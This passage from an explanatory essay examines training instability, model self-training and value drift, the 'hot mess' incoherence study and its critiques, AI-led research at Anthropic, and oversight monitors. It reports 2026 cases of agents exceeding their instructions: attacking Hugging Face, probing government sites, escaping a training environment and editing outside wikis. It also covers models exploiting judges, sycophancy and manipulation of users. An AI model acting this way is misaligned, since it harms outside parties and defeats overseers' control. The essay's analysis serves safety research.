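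The best evidence from a large run comes from *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters. Its developers monitored the optimizer and individual experts and found three recurring problems: numerical errors in the Muon optimizer, experts that stopped contributing even though the router's statistics looked normal, and activations that grew extremely large in only a few experts. After they fixed these, the full pretraining run had a single loss spike. The monitoring probably prevented some failures, but there was no comparison run to show how many. It tracked the sizes of numbers in known trouble spots and did not require understanding what the model had learned. There seems to be no published case in which reading a model's learned features stopped a large pretraining run from diverging.

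## Would more advanced systems fail in the same ways?

More advanced systems may be larger, train for longer, keep learning after release, or do part of their own research. Arguments about how they would fail mostly extrapolate trends from smaller or older models. Whether they would fail in the same ways depends on the type of failure. Developers will probably keep finding ways to deal with loss spikes, but slow changes in what a model has learned, or in what it aims for, could be harder to catch.

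### Does scale make training less stable?

Some evidence suggests that they would. Deeper models diverged more often on noisy text, and every model that trained on one language after another eventually got slower at learning a new one. Known fixes tend to address one mechanism each. QK-norm limits attention logits but doesn't stop output logits from drifting, and neither problem explains why experts in a mixture-of-experts model stop contributing. A new design can therefore fail in ways that existing fixes don't cover.

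But size alone is a poor predictor of instability. Rollbacks did not rise steadily with size among the K2-Horizon models, and Trinity Large, which is larger than all of them, finished without a spike after its developers changed the training recipe. Wortsman and colleagues used smaller models to predict a larger model's failure, so developers can sometimes find a problem before they pay for the larger run.

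Long runs could remain practical even with more rollbacks. At the K2-Horizon flagship's rate, a run ten times as long would need about 400 rollbacks instead of 40, but if each rollback undid the same amount of training as before, the share of computing power wasted would stay the same. Instability would stop a run only if failures came faster than the run could get past them, or if no good checkpoint was left.

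A rollback also depends on somebody noticing the problem. A loss spike shows up at once, but the loss may look normal while a model trains on its own mistakes.

### Can a model learn from its own conclusions?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued in online discussions that language models can't do open-ended continual learning without human input. He means learning something like what people have done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then building further fields on them with no outside teacher.

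Byrnes first argues that notes are not enough. He imagines a series of competent adults from a century before linear algebra existed, who each work for one hour, leave notes for the next person, and never return. He thinks they would never invent linear algebra, however good the notes, because nobody can absorb so many connected concepts in an hour. He expects a language model that keeps all its discoveries in its context to have the same trouble, so its weights would have to keep changing.

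The next difficulty is that a field that doesn't exist yet has no textbooks to train on. The model could think about a question, write up its conclusion, and train only on the write-up. Byrnes says this isn't obviously crazy and might work a little. But he expects the model to make mistakes, reinforce them through training, and then reason from them with confidence, so it gets worse in the long run.

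How fast this happens depends on how many mistakes get caught. Suppose each new conclusion is right 90% of the time and relies on all the earlier ones. A chain of ten is then entirely right only 35% of the time. If a check catches 80% of the wrong conclusions and rejects none of the right ones, about 98% of the accepted conclusions are right, and a chain of ten is entirely right 80% of the time. For a chain of 50, that falls to a third of the time, so a long-running system also needs a way to correct old mistakes. Byrnes points out that science has one, because new textbooks leave out ideas that turned out to be wrong, and he sees nothing comparable in released models.

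Others in these discussions disagreed. One suggested that a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, and developers could pretrain the next model on it, much as each human generation teaches the next. Byrnes replied that this amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own work. He is right that the mistakes could carry over, though a new network would start with its plasticity intact.

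Another participant corrected Byrnes on what happens when a model trains on its own raw output. Byrnes had said that its answers would narrow. But a model is already the best possible predictor of its own output, so with unlimited samples and ideal training nothing changes. Byrnes agreed, as long as the samples follow the model's own probabilities. Developers often sample at a lower "temperature" $T$, which favours likely tokens. If the model learns the new probabilities perfectly each time, a token that started with probability $p$ has, after $n$ rounds, a probability proportional to

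$$p^{\,1/T^n}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% and the temperature is 0.8, the more likely token's probability rises to 62% after one round, 78% after five and 98% after ten. Temperatures above 1 even out the probabilities instead. When samples are limited, chance also removes some variety, as it does in model collapse.

The most convincing reply is that model collapse comes from training on unchecked model output. An agent that runs experiments, gathers new data and asks people to review its results would be training on something quite different. Byrnes accepts that continual learning needs some kind of ground truth, but he also worries that this ground truth would in effect be an objective to maximise, and that enough training on it would dilute the decent behaviour the model had learned from human text.

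One participant proposed repeating "character training" throughout the process to reinforce the values the developer wants. Byrnes doubts that this would keep working. He thinks training a model on a promise to be honest works because honest words usually follow such a promise in human text. The further the weights move from pretraining, the less reason there is to rely on that pattern. A separate judge with fixed weights wouldn't drift, but a model optimised hard against it would probably learn to exploit it, and gentle optimisation might not correct the drift fast enough.

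Neither side has an example of a language model that has learned this way for years. R-Zero's voted answers became less accurate over successive rounds, which fits Byrnes's prediction for a system without an outside check. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect check and needed no human games. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many fields have a good enough check. Byrnes's pessimism seems more plausible for philosophy than for experimental science.

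### Could values drift from one model to the next?

Models now help produce the data that trains their successors, so a small fault in one could grow in later ones. Quintin Pope, with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, described this risk in "Supervising AIs improving AIs", a research agenda written when GPT-4 was new. They tentatively consider improving training data riskier than improving algorithms, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. Changing a network's design, for example, is unlikely to make a model more hostile.

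One of their examples is a model that cleans its own training text by removing anything it finds factually implausible. If it is slightly prejudiced against a group, it will remove too many favourable texts about that group, and the next model will learn a stronger prejudice. Suppose half the texts about the group are favourable, and each model removes 5% of the favourable ones but none of the others. The favourable share falls to 37% after ten rounds and 26% after twenty, even if the filter never gets more biased. If every model instead filtered the original collection with that same bias, the share would stay at about 49%, so keeping the original data makes a large difference, as it does with model collapse.

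The meaning of words could drift too. Pope and his collaborators give the example of reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a model's final answers became more accurate while its written reasoning contained more mistakes. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to understand the model would have been worse off. Pope and his collaborators suggest keeping a strong connection to human-written data, which would protect against this kind of failure.

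One method is meant to detect changes that nobody thought to test for. It takes samples from a model before and after training, sorts the texts into groups by topic, and compares how much of each group came from each version. If 90% of the positive statements about geese come from the newer version, training has probably made the model more positive about geese.

The agenda describes plausible mechanisms but doesn't measure drift over many generations. Developers can interrupt the process as long as people choose and inspect the training data, but that protection weakens as models do more of this work.

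### Can AI systems repair their own training?

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic's own figures, which Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborates, which means it does large parts of a task under close direction.

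Anthropic found no area of this work at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a system at that level would, on its own, identify a problem, decide what to do, test a solution and put it into use. At AL4, an engineer might ask Claude to find out why the loss keeps spiking, whereas at AL5 Claude would notice the spikes and change the network without being asked.

AI systems seem well suited to finding the cause of a training failure when the failure is easy to reproduce. Much of Qiu and Yao's work to explain the GPT-2 explosion was patient and repetitive, with a clear result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on a related skill, rerunning the code behind a published paper and confirming its results. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this skill, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

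However, the index doesn't measure how well Claude repairs training, or even how much faster research has become. Mint reports that Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, so outsiders may be able to check such figures in future.

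Such a check would be useful. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found the conclusion poorly supported. Its objections to the staff survey behind the report included the sample size and the framing of the questions. The newer index avoids some of these problems by using work records. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

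The speed-up so far seems moderate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. A simple calculation shows why a large share of the work need not mean a large gain. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

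$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

With $p$ at 26%, the speedup can't exceed a factor of 1.35, even if that 26% of the work takes no time. Claude also speeds up some of the other 74%, so the real gain could be higher. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

An AI system can suggest a hundred possible causes for a spike, but testing them in a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 still takes a great deal of computing power. AI help will probably matter most for failures that also appear in small models, where testing takes less.

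### Are the failures of capable models random or systematic?

A model that trained smoothly can still fail at its task, either by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different and senseless each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that fears about superintelligent AI usually assume the first kind of failure, in which a system consistently pursues one wrong goal. He pointed out that humans are clever and yet a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. In his survey, one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

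Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2+\text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average.

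| Four answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, where the model gives a probability for each option, they used a version based on the KL divergence. If $y$ is the right answer, $f$ the model's probabilities in one attempt and $\bar f$ their average over attempts (taken on a logarithmic scale), then

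$$\text{error}=D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

The first term plays the part of bias and the second that of variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

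The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became slightly less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate test, small transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. The larger of these had less error overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

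Averaging several answers reduced the incoherence. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If three quarters of the error comes from variance, averaging 32 answers cuts its share to about 9%. But an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a LessWrong user, disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objecting mainly to how the paper measures incoherence. Under that measure, a model with almost no bias and very little variance counts as highly incoherent, even though it is almost never wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A superintelligent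 system could therefore be "incoherent" in this sense and still be very good at achieving its goals.

RobertM also thinks the paper overstates the effect of size. As the Gemma 3 models got larger, incoherence fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. He adds that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is not evidence about whether a capable model would have the wrong goal.

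A more theoretical dispute is about how likely consistent goal-seekers are to arise at all. Hägele and colleagues note that systems that optimise a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all systems that change over time. According to the critique, systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, but training produces them anyway because it doesn't search at random. This reply seems right, especially since AI companies are training models to pursue long tasks.

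*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* raises a doubt about the comparison of long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. The scatter in answers would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

One of the paper's authors accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and said he would rather call it "cross-sample error-consistency". He also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. In their blog summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the link between coherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, and say their most robust finding is that variance grows on long tasks.

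That finding comes from models available in summer 2025 and from tasks with a known right answer. The failures it describes also aren't collapse in the sense of a damaged network, since a second attempt often succeeds. The paper predicts that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting systematic error would dominate as other errors shrink.

### Why did OpenAI pause training in 2026?

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, in July and September, because its agents had done things outside their instructions. Neither pause followed a reported training collapse.

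The July pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since written about AI systems taking "dangerous actions that no human directed", and says it may have to slow the growth of capabilities to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks.

News reports mention two separate events in connection with the September pause. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) says the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents gathering information from government websites had gone beyond their instructions. The agencies involved reported no access to non-public information and no damage. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI's own report links the pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on September 20.

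In a disclosure note quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pauses advanced model development after AI agents bypass safeguards again*, OpenAI attributed the incident to a gap in the controls on network access. The company stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. The note doesn't mention a rising loss or falling ability. The agents' ability to carry out long tasks was part of what made them dangerous.

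The incidents also fit poorly with the idea of a hot mess. Agents that use unapproved means to gather the information they were sent for are still pursuing a goal. But nobody has published repeated attempts at the same tasks, so it is impossible to say how consistent the behaviour was.

A developer can't rely on the loss curve to catch this kind of failure. Digital Trends also links Anthropic's Claude models to similar incidents. Anthropic passes every action of its internal research agents through an automatic monitor. Raj reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions, though some may have been harmless. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them.

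The public may hear about such behaviour late. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an episode in which agents wrote to outside websites. OpenAI acknowledged it only after independent researchers published a report, and then promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

### Would a collapse make AI safer?

Instability would be a safeguard if advanced systems reliably broke down before they became dangerous. The evidence from training runs gives little reason to expect this, because developers have usually found a way to finish them and have strong commercial reasons to keep trying. Loss of plasticity could limit a model that learns indefinitely, but a developer can start again with a new network. Byrnes argues for a stronger limit, that language models can't build new fields by themselves, but he expects some future kind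 of AI to do so.

Divergence in an ordinary pretraining run harms nobody outside the company, because users never see the broken model. If a model keeps learning after release, however, a failure could harm the people using it. With updates as frequent as those of Cursor's Composer, a bad one could reach users the same day unless testing caught it. Random errors also matter more in systems already in use, because agents take long sequences of actions that nobody can undo. The results of Hägele and colleagues are relevant to this risk, as is the case of the email agent that lost its instruction to ask before deleting.

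The most worrying failures damage a model's aims but leave its abilities intact. Standard tests did not detect the problem in either OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o or the models that learned to manipulate a few simulated users. These cases show that training can make a model behave worse without making it visibly less capable. The 2026 incidents are weaker evidence, because the published accounts don't establish whether training damaged the agents' aims or never gave them good enough ones.

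Developers also have less incentive to look for such damage. A diverged run produces no model to sell, so developers have to fix it, but a model with slightly worse aims still works. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Raj, though the company cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. Better remedies for loss spikes won't help with damaged aims, and could even make the problem worse by allowing a model to train longer on a reward that teaches it the wrong thing.
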